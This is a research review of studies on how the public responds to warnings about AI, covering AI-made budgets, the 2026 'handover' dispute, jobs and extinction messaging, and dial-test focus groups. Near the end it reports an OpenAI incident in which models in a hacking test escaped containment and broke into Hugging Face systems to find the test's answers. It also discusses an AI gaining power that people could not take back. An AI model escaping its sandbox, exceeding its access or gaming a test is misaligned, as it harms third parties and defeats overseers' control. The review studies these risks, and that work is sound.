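People were less willing to accept a budget when an AI had set it, even though everyone saw the same chart of how the money would be spent. When the AI decided alone, ratings fell by roughly 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations. People rated citizens' influence at only 1.90 out of 5 even when politicians decided, so that rating could not fall much further.

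People accepted AI advice much more readily than AI rule, even though they rated the process that combined AI and politicians almost as automated as the one without politicians (4.2 compared with 4.5 out of 5). A politician's approval may be enough to make a largely automated decision acceptable. If so, officials could keep approving an AI's choices long after they had stopped making their own, and few people would object.

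The sample was not representative, and 59 percent of participants had a university-level education. Not everyone rejects AI rule outright. Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 survey in which 25 percent of Europeans favored letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

Applying the experiment to benevolent overreach raises a larger problem. Starke and Lünich expected participants to think an AI would meet the budget's goals better than politicians would, but participants thought it would do worse. They may have rejected the AI because they doubted its competence, so the results may not tell us how people would respond in the harder case, where they believe the AI would decide well.

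*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) came closer to that case. In a preregistered experiment in Britain, participants read about public services run by people or with AI, covering taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. When the text described AI making a service more efficient, participants trusted government more but felt they had less control.

Other versions of the text named one of three problems with handing a task to AI: nobody can understand its decisions, the government cannot easily take the task back, or citizens cannot challenge the result. Trust and the feeling of control both fell sharply. Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for a possible long-term pattern in which early benefits hide a growing dependence on AI. However, their experiment measured reactions to a single description and didn't follow people over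 time to see whether that dependence develops.

Both experiments measure legitimacy, or whether people think a decision-maker has the right to decide and does so properly. People can find a decision illegitimate without finding it dangerous. They might object to setting a park's opening hours by lottery, for example, but few would fear it. An AI that gives good results and wins public trust could score well on legitimacy while becoming impossible to remove. To study benevolent overreach as a danger, researchers would need to ask people how likely they think a handover of power to such an AI is, whether anyone could reverse it, and how bad it would be if nobody could.

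### The dispute of November 2026

An argument within the AI industry brought the benevolent-overreach framing into the news on November 25, 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions and past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

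An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

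Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

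All these executives publicly oppose AI rule, but which decisions count as ruling remains in dispute. A "life-critical" decision could be when a car should brake or which patients a health service should treat, and a voter might gladly let AI make the first but not the second. How a position is described also matters. On the same day, an Axios headline presented Amodei's company as the source of a vision of surrendering human agency, while a Newsweek headline presented him as warning against it. An experiment could randomly assign people to read one of these two accounts and ask what they thought Anthropic wanted.

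Some people objected without predicting any harm. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". Pollsters who asked Moore's supporters only how dangerous AI is would miss this reason for opposing it.

Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, describes how control could pass to AI without any benevolent intention. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adapted from a Harvard lecture, considers how people can keep control of their institutions. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry share a belief that a future in which AI sidelines humans is inevitable, not that it is good.

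A sense of inevitability could weaken a warning's effect on action. In the British focus groups, Diffusion found that participants who talked about machines outrunning people tended to have given up on institutions, while those who talked about the rich and powerful were more likely to still demand action. But one researcher did most of the coding, and only 22 of the 48 participants fell clearly into either camp. People who already believe in political action may simply prefer to talk about politics.

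In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that Amodei's support for democratic control conflicts with what his company is doing, because nobody voted for a project to replace people with machines. This objection connects the handover to concentrated power because it concerns the few people who chose to build the AI, so it would apply even if the AI governed well.

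## Do warnings about jobs and children move people more than warnings of catastrophe?

Polls show broad support for regulating AI, yet few people join a campaign about it. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the research group Social Change Lab calls this a "mobilization gap". Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners could close it by talking about jobs and children instead of extinction, and Americans in their MaxDiff test preferred those messages. But people can prefer a message without it changing what they want or do. In experiments with control groups, warnings about jobs had mixed effects, and none of those experiments tested a warning about children.

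### Eighteen messages on six themes

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people across the United States to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages drawn at random and chose the best and worst in each set. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

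The table lists the themes roughly from best to worst. The matches to the five framings are again approximate.

| Theme | Nearest framing | Overall result | Groups that responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Near harm | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Near harm | High, with little difference between its three messages | Women, people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Misused tool | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
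| Inequality | Near harm, concentration of power | Often picked as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Near harm | Often picked as least compelling | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Rogue machine | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24 |

In the study's detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This differs from the abstract, which reports that it did worst in every group.

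The rule that "concrete beats catastrophic" fits the top and bottom of the ranking but not the middle. Inequality and mental health are near harms, and both did poorly. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic theme, did better than either. The researchers suspect that worries about global security raised the weapons scores. Even so, the result suggests that Americans will consider a warning about mass death when people and weapons cause it.

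Respondents saw 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages in all, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times. That is enough to rank the individual messages fairly precisely, but the results for themes are less certain because each theme depends on only three messages. One message, about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real, lowered the mental-health theme's average score. Without it, the average was zero, which means that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

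Luck with individual messages probably doesn't explain the main result. If theme made no difference and every order of the six themes were equally likely, jobs and children would take the top two places, with existential risk last, only once in 60 times. It is harder to rule out that the researchers wrote better messages for some themes than for others. Their survey in five countries four months earlier had already suggested that jobs and relationships were promising themes, and messages of equal length can still differ in quality. Other writers might produce stronger messages about existential risk.

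The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they advocate a public movement on AI risk. They therefore have an interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do poorly, since they regard extinction as a real danger and want policies that prevent it.

A larger problem is that respondents were predicting their own behavior. They ranked jobs as the theme most likely to make them act, but in focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs and yet rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The test also had no control group, so it couldn't show whether any message made people more willing to act.

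### Three explanations from other fields

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to move people.

- People avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defend their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. The supporting research covers subjects such as advertising and conversations among people with advanced cancer.
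- People underestimate exponential growth. Experiments since the 1970s have found this even among highly educated people. Someone with this bias may find it unrealistic that AI could help build better AI and improve very quickly.
- People engage less with things they cannot relate to themselves. This explanation draws on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they connect it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

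All three theories come from research on other subjects. The researchers call their use of them "inferential" and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theories apply to warnings about AI. The MaxDiff test measured only which messages people preferred. It could not show whether a low rank for extinction meant that people were avoiding thoughts of death, doubted that the danger was real, or could not see what a petition would do about it.

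The test results fit some of these explanations badly. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too. Focus group participants also kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides made news because of their conversations with chatbots. Terror management theory mainly concerns a person's own death, so the deaths of strangers may not trigger the same defense, but a weapon of mass destruction could kill the reader too.

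The self-reference explanation fits better, though not in its simplest form. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs, even though many of them have presumably retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. People in these groups may have been thinking of grandchildren, neighbors or the country. Their responses may depend on whether they can picture someone being harmed, even if it isn't them.

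Trippenbach and colleagues consider an awkward case for their theory, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They reply that people already knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it makes familiarity the important factor instead of death, and familiarity can change. The MaxDiff test ran in October 2025, before the news that AI agents had escaped from a controlled test, so a warning about losing control of AI may now have some of the real examples it lacked then.

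The researchers also examined online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 with the news of Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time after years near zero. This is the study's only evidence of behavior that researchers did not prompt. But it comes from one news event, and searching for a term shows curiosity rather than support for a particular law. The researchers call the search data illustrative but limited.

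### What warnings about jobs change

Three randomized experiments measured how people responded to a warning about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech about automation and AI, and a control group read none. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who told some of their 2,440 American participants when "transformative AI" would cause job losses. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) showed short videos to about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025.

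| Experiment | Warning | What changed | What did not clearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | A speech predicting fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons" | The share who wanted politicians to intervene rose by 6.7 percentage points | Willingness to sign a petition |
| Menon and Zhang, in UC Merced | A forecast of job losses from AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Concern about unemployment caused by technology rose when the three groups were combined | Support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining |
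| Merritt and colleagues | A two-minute video on AI's potential to displace workers | Plans to adopt AI and to argue for its use fell by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and staffing plans by 0.2 | Willingness to argue for hiring |

The first two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the control group of Battiston and colleagues, 64 percent already wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic speech raised support by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. The increase was about 11 points in Italy, 6 in the United States and 3 in Germany, where it could easily be due to chance. But wanting politicians to intervene is different from wanting a particular policy. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, and by similar amounts, so the warning itself probably didn't cause those increases. A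 tax on robots was an exception. It had clearly more support after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

Menon and Zhang asked only about particular policies, so their finding of no effect matches this pattern. If their four groups were equal in size, they had roughly an 85 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations when they combined the three forecasts, but they could have missed a smaller one. Their forecasts also contained no political promise, whereas the pessimistic speech ended with a pledge to protect workers. Some of its readers may have been responding to that pledge, which strongly implied that politicians should act.

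*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, similarly distinguishes disliking AI from demanding concrete, punitive policies, and argues that the path from one to the other is long in American politics. The experiments support this for the effect of a single message, but they cannot show what years of actual layoffs would do.

#### Sooner is not necessarily more alarming

In a March 2024 experiment by Menon and Zhang, telling people that workers would be replaced sooner did not generally increase their concern about job loss or their support for any of the policies in the study. Participants read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and only the date varied. The experiment directly tested an assumption often made in the case for near harms, that people react more strongly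 to a danger that is close in time.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found the distant date more credible. That is plausible, but the lack of a significant effect from the other two forecasts doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worked better. It is safer to conclude that bringing the date forward by decades made little difference.

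This suggests that campaigners gain little by attaching an early date to a danger people find hard to imagine, and the same could be true of extinction. It does not refute Trippenbach and colleagues, who recommend emphasizing harms that people can already see, because harms predicted for 2026 were not yet visible in 2024.

#### From saying to signing

Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the optimistic, pessimistic and balanced speeches. The pessimistic speech, a plain warning about jobs, had no noticeable effect. It raised willingness to sign any of the petitions by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.7 to 3.3. The optimistic and balanced speeches lowered it by 3.0 and 3.5 points, so the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, applies only to those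 two.

At the end of the survey, respondents could follow a link and sign. About 43 percent of the whole sample had said they would, but only 320 people (3 percent) did, roughly one in fifteen of those who had said yes. The polling company didn't allow the link to appear right after the question, which may have reduced the number of signatures. The researchers could not match signatures to the speeches people had read, so even this experiment cannot show whether a warning about jobs increased real signing. The gap between saying and signing is still a strong reason for caution about the MaxDiff test, which relied on what people said would make them act.

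The pessimistic speech did move one group, people over 65, whose willingness to sign the pessimistic petition rose by 7.7 points. The researchers examined a dozen groups, and this result holds after correcting for that many comparisons. It also matches the MaxDiff test, in which people of this age responded most strongly to messages about jobs. Blue-collar workers, who might seem to have more at stake, became no more willing to sign.

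Older people may be worried about the whole economy or about younger relatives. The speeches did not make working people expect to lose their own jobs, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that people are mainly concerned about jobs across society. A campaign that tells workers they will be the next to lose their jobs may therefore miss people's main concern.

The effects on policy views did not last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened in between, and with the smaller sample the researchers could have missed a small remaining effect. The fading effect of one speech also does not show that a campaign would fail if it repeated its message many times.

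#### Why managers reacted so strongly

The effect on managers was about three times as large as the speech experiment's effect on demand for intervention. After the video about job displacement, about two in three managers scored below the control group's average on plans to adopt AI. A video about AI's benefits for productivity had no overall effect, probably because most managers were already enthusiastic. Before the videos, around 70 percent expected their team's use of AI to grow, and only 13 percent expected AI mainly to displace workers, so the warning differed from what most already believed.

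Managers also have some control over the outcome because they can decide not to buy the software, while voters who worry about jobs depend on a legislature to act. But the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that this is the reason, and Merritt and colleagues measured managers' intentions a few minutes after the video, not what they later did.

A warning about lost jobs had the unwelcome side effect of making managers plan for slightly fewer workers, mainly in the United States, perhaps because uncertainty led them to put off all kinds of decisions. Slower adoption of AI in offices also would not necessarily reduce catastrophic risk, since developers could keep building more capable systems.

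### Can near harms carry the larger warning?

Trippenbach and colleagues also want to prevent catastrophe, so their advice depends on warnings about jobs and children eventually helping to prevent it. They argue that when few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials decide it, and the technology industry is well placed to win. The warnings would make more voters care, and politicians would then face demands from several groups at once and pass laws. Those laws would create tests, inspectors and reporting duties that governments could later apply to larger dangers. The researchers compare this with environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a lasting agenda, though they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction.

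The first link has some support, since people in the Zurich experiments worried more about immediate harms than existential ones. A campaigner who starts with immediate harms is therefore raising something people already worry about. The last link is the weakest. The table lists measures that Trippenbach and colleagues mention in connection with chatbots and suicide, and adds what each would have to cover to reduce catastrophic risk. The second and third columns are this report's analysis, not findings from the study.

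| Measure | What it could do for teenagers | What it would also have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm | Help with weapons, attempts to escape control, and models a company uses internally before release |
| Independent audits | Check that a company follows its child-safety rules | The training and security of the most capable models |
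| Legal liability | Make a company pay a family it has harmed | Harm too large for any company to pay for |
| Transparency and protection for whistleblowers | Reveal harms to young users that a company knows about | Dangerous abilities of models that the public has never seen |
| Age restrictions | Keep minors away from some chatbots | Nothing that an age limit could provide |

The best argument for the strategy is that a regulator with staff, legal powers and access to the companies could add weapons tests to self-harm tests more easily than a government could create a regulator from nothing. But someone would still have to ask for the weapons tests, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans, which calm the public without giving the government any new capacity. They also warn that the industry could portray the campaign as a moral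 panic. They therefore advise campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules.

Concern about jobs may lead to policies that do even less to prevent catastrophe. Battiston and colleagues offered participants nine policies, including a higher minimum wage, a universal income, unemployment benefits, training and a tax on robots. Most of these would help workers without changing what AI companies build. Stronger regulation of AI could cover dangerous systems, depending on the law, while tax credits for innovation might speed up development. A movement could win most of what it wanted on jobs and leave the risk of extinction unchanged. But if workers won strict limits on automation, this might reduce the money available for building more powerful AI.

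Past campaigns give some reason to doubt that separate concerns about AI will merge as Trippenbach and colleagues hope. In a 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab describes resistance to particular harms, such as wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, as "disparate and localized". It contrasts these efforts with the climate movement, which turned scattered concerns into a worldwide demand. Concerns about AI had not merged in this way by mid-2025.

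Other people want near harms at the center for a different reason. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* quotes advice that AI should resonate as an issue "affecting people’s material lives". Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the institute, connects this to the growing power of technology companies. A campaigner who thinks these harms are the main problem would count a law that protects workers as a success even if it did nothing about extinction, while one who thinks extinction is the main problem would worry that the law might use up the political attention available for AI. They could work together for years before discovering that they disagree about when the campaign has achieved enough to stop.

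#### The case for saying what you fear

Speakers can instead state the danger they believe in, as Soares and his co-author did in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Trippenbach and colleagues use that sentence as their example of a message that most people are likely to dismiss. They did not test it in a way that could support this claim, and the survey at Soares's Harvard talk is weak evidence against the claim.

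One practical argument for candor is that legislators write laws for the problem people bring to them. If they hear only about teenagers and chatbots, they have no reason to regulate a model that no teenager can use, or to consider stopping a project before anyone has been hurt. A person who expects catastrophe within a few years also cannot wait a decade for rules on near-term harms to broaden.

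The other argument concerns trust. A speaker who fears extinction but talks only about jobs hides the main reason for the campaign. Some Americans already suspect that AI leaders' warnings are marketing, and people who discover a hidden motive may stop believing the warnings about jobs too. No experiment here measured that reaction, but the strategy is already published, and any opponent can quote it.

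However, someone who worries about both unemployment and extinction can honestly open with unemployment, as long as they raise extinction before the audience has to decide what to support. Dial tests in 2026 tried a sequence of this kind, moving from present problems to emerging and then future ones. The evidence on near harms supports opening with them. It gives much less support to leaving out catastrophe, since the Zurich experiments found little sign that warnings of extinction distract readers from present harms.

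## What makes a warning about AI believable?

After choosing which danger to warn about, a campaigner still has to decide how frightening to sound, whether to tell a story, who should speak and what evidence to offer. Controlled studies cover tone and storytelling. The research on speakers is indirect, and the most striking result about what evidence to offer comes from a few focus groups.

### Fear and hope

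Frightening articles about AI raise perceived risk more than hopeful ones do, even though readers find the frightening ones less credible. For the Oxford dissertation *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused them or because people lost control of them. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

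| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | The fear article raised it most, followed by the mixed article and the hope article |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it, with no significant differences among them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Plans to read or talk about the risks | The fear and hope articles each raised them slightly |

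Of those who read the fear article, 9 percent gave existential risk the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people against 6, a difference too large to be due to chance. The article also reduced the share who gave the lowest rating to a third of the control group's.

To explain these results, Roniger used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, such as an emotion. Readers who felt more afraid saw more risk. The fear article's lower credibility reduced perceived risk, but not enough to cancel this out. People can apparently trust an article less and still come away more worried. The experiment covered a single reading, so it cannot show whether readers would listen to the same source again.

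The explanation is less certain than the ranking of the articles, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely both to feel afraid while reading about it and to rate the risk as high, so fear and perceived risk would be correlated even if fear had no effect of its own.

The hope article produced the highest average support for an agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but its lead over the other two articles was not significant. With about 300 people per group, a gap between two articles had to reach roughly 0.16 standard deviations to count as significant, so the study could have missed a small advantage for either tone. Roniger attributes the hope article's slight lead at least partly to its credibility and to readers' greater confidence that regulation would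 work. The information that something could be done may have helped. Feeling hopeful doesn't seem to have been the reason, since fear was the emotion associated with more support.

Readers who felt more hopeful were less supportive of a pause in AI development. This makes sense, because a reader who has just learned that efforts to reduce the risk are promising has less reason to want development to stop. Campaigns for a pause and for a regulator might therefore need different articles.

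Roniger acknowledges that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, had trouble choosing among statistical methods and had one summer for her first study of this kind. In replies to readers, she adds that she wrote the articles herself to keep them comparable, but that they certainly differ in more than emotion. Because there was only one article per tone, a clearer example or a better paragraph could explain part of any difference. She finds it hard to give firm advice based on this study alone. The result for perceived risk is the most solid, since the same difference appeared in all her measures of existential risk.

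### One victim or many

Writers can also make a danger easier to picture by telling the story of one person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia, which Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. Each participant read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Every story had two versions, one that followed an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them for consistency.

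Concern rose after every story and ended up 0.06 points higher among people who had read about an individual (p = 0.016). In a sample this large, split evenly, that p-value corresponds to a difference of at most about 0.1 standard deviations, half of what researchers conventionally call small. Clearer Thinking's earlier test of longer descriptions with examples found no significant effect, but that test was too small to detect an effect of this size, so the two results are compatible.

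The study is inconsistent about which stories were more vivid. The text describes the stories about individuals as more vivid, while a chart caption describes the stories about groups that way. The caption is almost certainly wrong. In the published analysis, moving from an individual victim to statistics lowered concern through its effect on vividness. If vivid stories raise concern, as the study concludes, the statistical stories must have been less vivid.

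Vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points. The study also considered whether an individual's story made the risk feel more controllable, but this contributed almost nothing. The researchers conclude that vividness fully explains the advantage of individual victims, but their evidence is too weak to show this. The unexplained part was 0.02 points with a standard error of 0.03, so it could be zero or as large as the whole effect. Vividness was also self-reported, like the emotions in Roniger's study, and people who are more easily alarmed may report more of it.

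Existential risk is hard to convey through the story of one victim because it could harm billions of people and hasn't harmed anyone yet. But the victim can be hypothetical. The most compelling story in the study was set in the future and described a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, while the others came from news reports. Since this was only one story, it may have succeeded more because it was about a nerve agent than because it was told as a story. It was also easy to imagine, because everyone knows that people use poisons to kill. Readers have no similar knowledge to draw on when a story is about software that disobeys its makers.

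The researchers suggest replacing abstract illustrations with ones that are easier to imagine. Their abstract example is a request that an AI copy a strawberry cell by cell. Writers have used it to explain how hard it is to make a powerful system do a simple task safely. The researchers prefer a description of AI systems that earn money and rent hardware until their "population" reaches billions. The study tested neither illustration, and neither describes a victim. The second may be more alarming, but it explains a different problem from the strawberry example.

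### Words without a speaker

A warning's success may also depend on who gives it. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, an Institute for Family Studies report, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, some in a national sample and others in six states. Participants read quotations from five prominent people in random order. The survey didn't name the speakers, so it can't show whether knowing who gave a warning changed how people responded to it.

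| Who said it | Gist of the statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must make moral judgment a basic part of their work | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, a Republican senator | AI works against working people and helps install a rich and powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser | The United States must help its companies win and remove red tape | 35% |
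| Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

The results compare five statements that differ in topic, tone and how much they ask of the listener. Because the names were removed, the results don't measure whether people trust a pope more than an investor. The pope's sentence called for justice and "a genuine reverence for life", which few people would oppose, and someone who loves AI could agree with it as readily as someone who fears it. None of the statements warned of extinction or of a machine out of control.

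Hawley's statement is the closest to a warning, and it combines the concentration-of-power framing with concern about jobs. It did better than any of the optimistic statements. But 71 percent of voters in the same survey called AI concerning or a big threat, so many people who worry about AI did not endorse his version of the worry. Most of them probably didn't reject it either. Toscano and Stone report that Hawley's statement and the pope's had the highest net agreement, meaning agreement minus disagreement. For Altman's statement, 38 percent of voters agreed and 18 percent disagreed, a net of 20 points. For Hawley's net to be higher, fewer than 24 percent must have disagreed with his statement, which leaves about a third of voters or more with no view either way.

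The institute has publicly opposed attempts to block states from regulating AI, so it has a stake in the results. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word their questions neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry.

Adding names would turn this into a test of whether the speaker matters. Researchers could show a random half of the sample each quotation with its author's name and the other half the same words without it. Democrats who agree with Hawley's sentence might agree less once they learn that a Republican said it. Another version could credit the same sentence to different people. Experiments on AI have rarely varied the speaker, though one compares a scientist with a journalist. Roniger lists the choice of communicator among the questions researchers still need to study.

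The existing evidence is only suggestive. In the Existential Risk Observatory's study, trusted news outlets raised concern more than a less trusted one did, but each outlet's text was different. In the AI Impacts survey, the argument from expert opinion ranked last.

### From warnings to an incident

AI executives know the technology well and profit from it, so listeners may hear their warnings as a confession or as advertising. One respondent told the Institute for Family Studies that "AI was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves." In Politico's poll, about a quarter of Americans considered such warnings marketing.

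Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, 2026. The July script included the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Because the script used all three names, we can't tell whether conservatives distrusted one of these men, all of them, or technology executives in general.

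For August, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of a recent incident at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an internal test of their hacking skills. The company had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure the full extent of those skills, and had tried to keep the models off the open internet. The models got online anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

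Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering. It does not give separate results for conservatives and liberals. The firm had expected that starting with present problems would earn enough trust to introduce future ones, but listeners needed to hear a real example first.

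The recommended script therefore starts with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, then describes the OpenAI incident, and only then turns to catastrophe. It covers people who cause mass harm with AI, people who use AI to control others, and finally AI that threatens humans by itself. It ends with six proposals:

- government tests of AI systems for risks
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
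- a way for companies to shut off an AI system in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- state safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

Participants in July had supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People may not need to believe in the largest danger to support these measures, although that belief could still affect how much they care about them.

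Conservatives and liberals had different reservations about regulation. Conservatives accepted it grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. This fits Roniger's remark that Republicans saw more risk in AI but were less willing to regulate it. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of these men favored a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

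### What the dial tests cannot separate

Engagious may be right that the incident made catastrophe seem plausible, but the August script differed from the July script in several other ways, each of which could have made the warning easier to believe.

| Change in August | How it could have helped |
|---|---|
| The account of the OpenAI incident | It gave listeners a real example |
| No appeal to Musk, Altman and Amodei | Conservatives no longer heard the warning from people they may distrust |
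| An admission that the risk sounds like science fiction | It answered an objection before listeners could raise it |
| "AI is dehumanizing" in place of "AI is making people dumber" | Fewer listeners lost confidence in the script before it reached catastrophe |

The effect of replacing the executives is the hardest to separate from the effect of the incident, since both changes were in the same part of the script. Conservatives might have responded just as well to a script that dropped the executives without replacing them. The claim about dehumanization clearly scored better than the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because AI users did not think this was happening to them. Listeners who reject one claim may be more suspicious of the next.

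The news also changed between the rounds. On August 18, two days before the last session, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported new details about the OpenAI agents and demands for action from members of Congress. Most participants had not heard of the incident, so this coverage probably had little direct effect on them, though it could have made the general mood more anxious.

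Chance could also explain the effect. Engagious does not report how many people took part or what the dials showed, so we cannot calculate how likely it is that the August groups happened to contain more receptive people. A "sizable" effect could be 5 points on the dial or 30. Nobody randomly assigned participants to the two scripts, and even large groups would not have fixed that problem.

A survey experiment could separate the two main explanations with four scripts. One would cite the executives, one would describe the incident, one would do both, and one would do neither. With 800 people spread evenly across the scripts, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations from either element, because each comparison would use all 800. To test whether the executives convince liberals more than conservatives, they would need about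 3,200 people, half from each group, for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups' reactions.

It is also unclear who paid for the tests. Engagious names no client or funder in its summary of them. NPR's *5 takeaways from a year of listening to swing voters* (2026) describes Engagious as a messaging firm that helps run monthly online focus groups with swing voters, but that is a separate project, on which NPR is a partner. The funding matters because Engagious was developing a "pro-safety" script and tested it against a "techno-optimistic" one, whose claims about health, food and the economy many participants did not believe. A funder who wanted AI regulation would have had little reason to make the opposing script as strong as possible.

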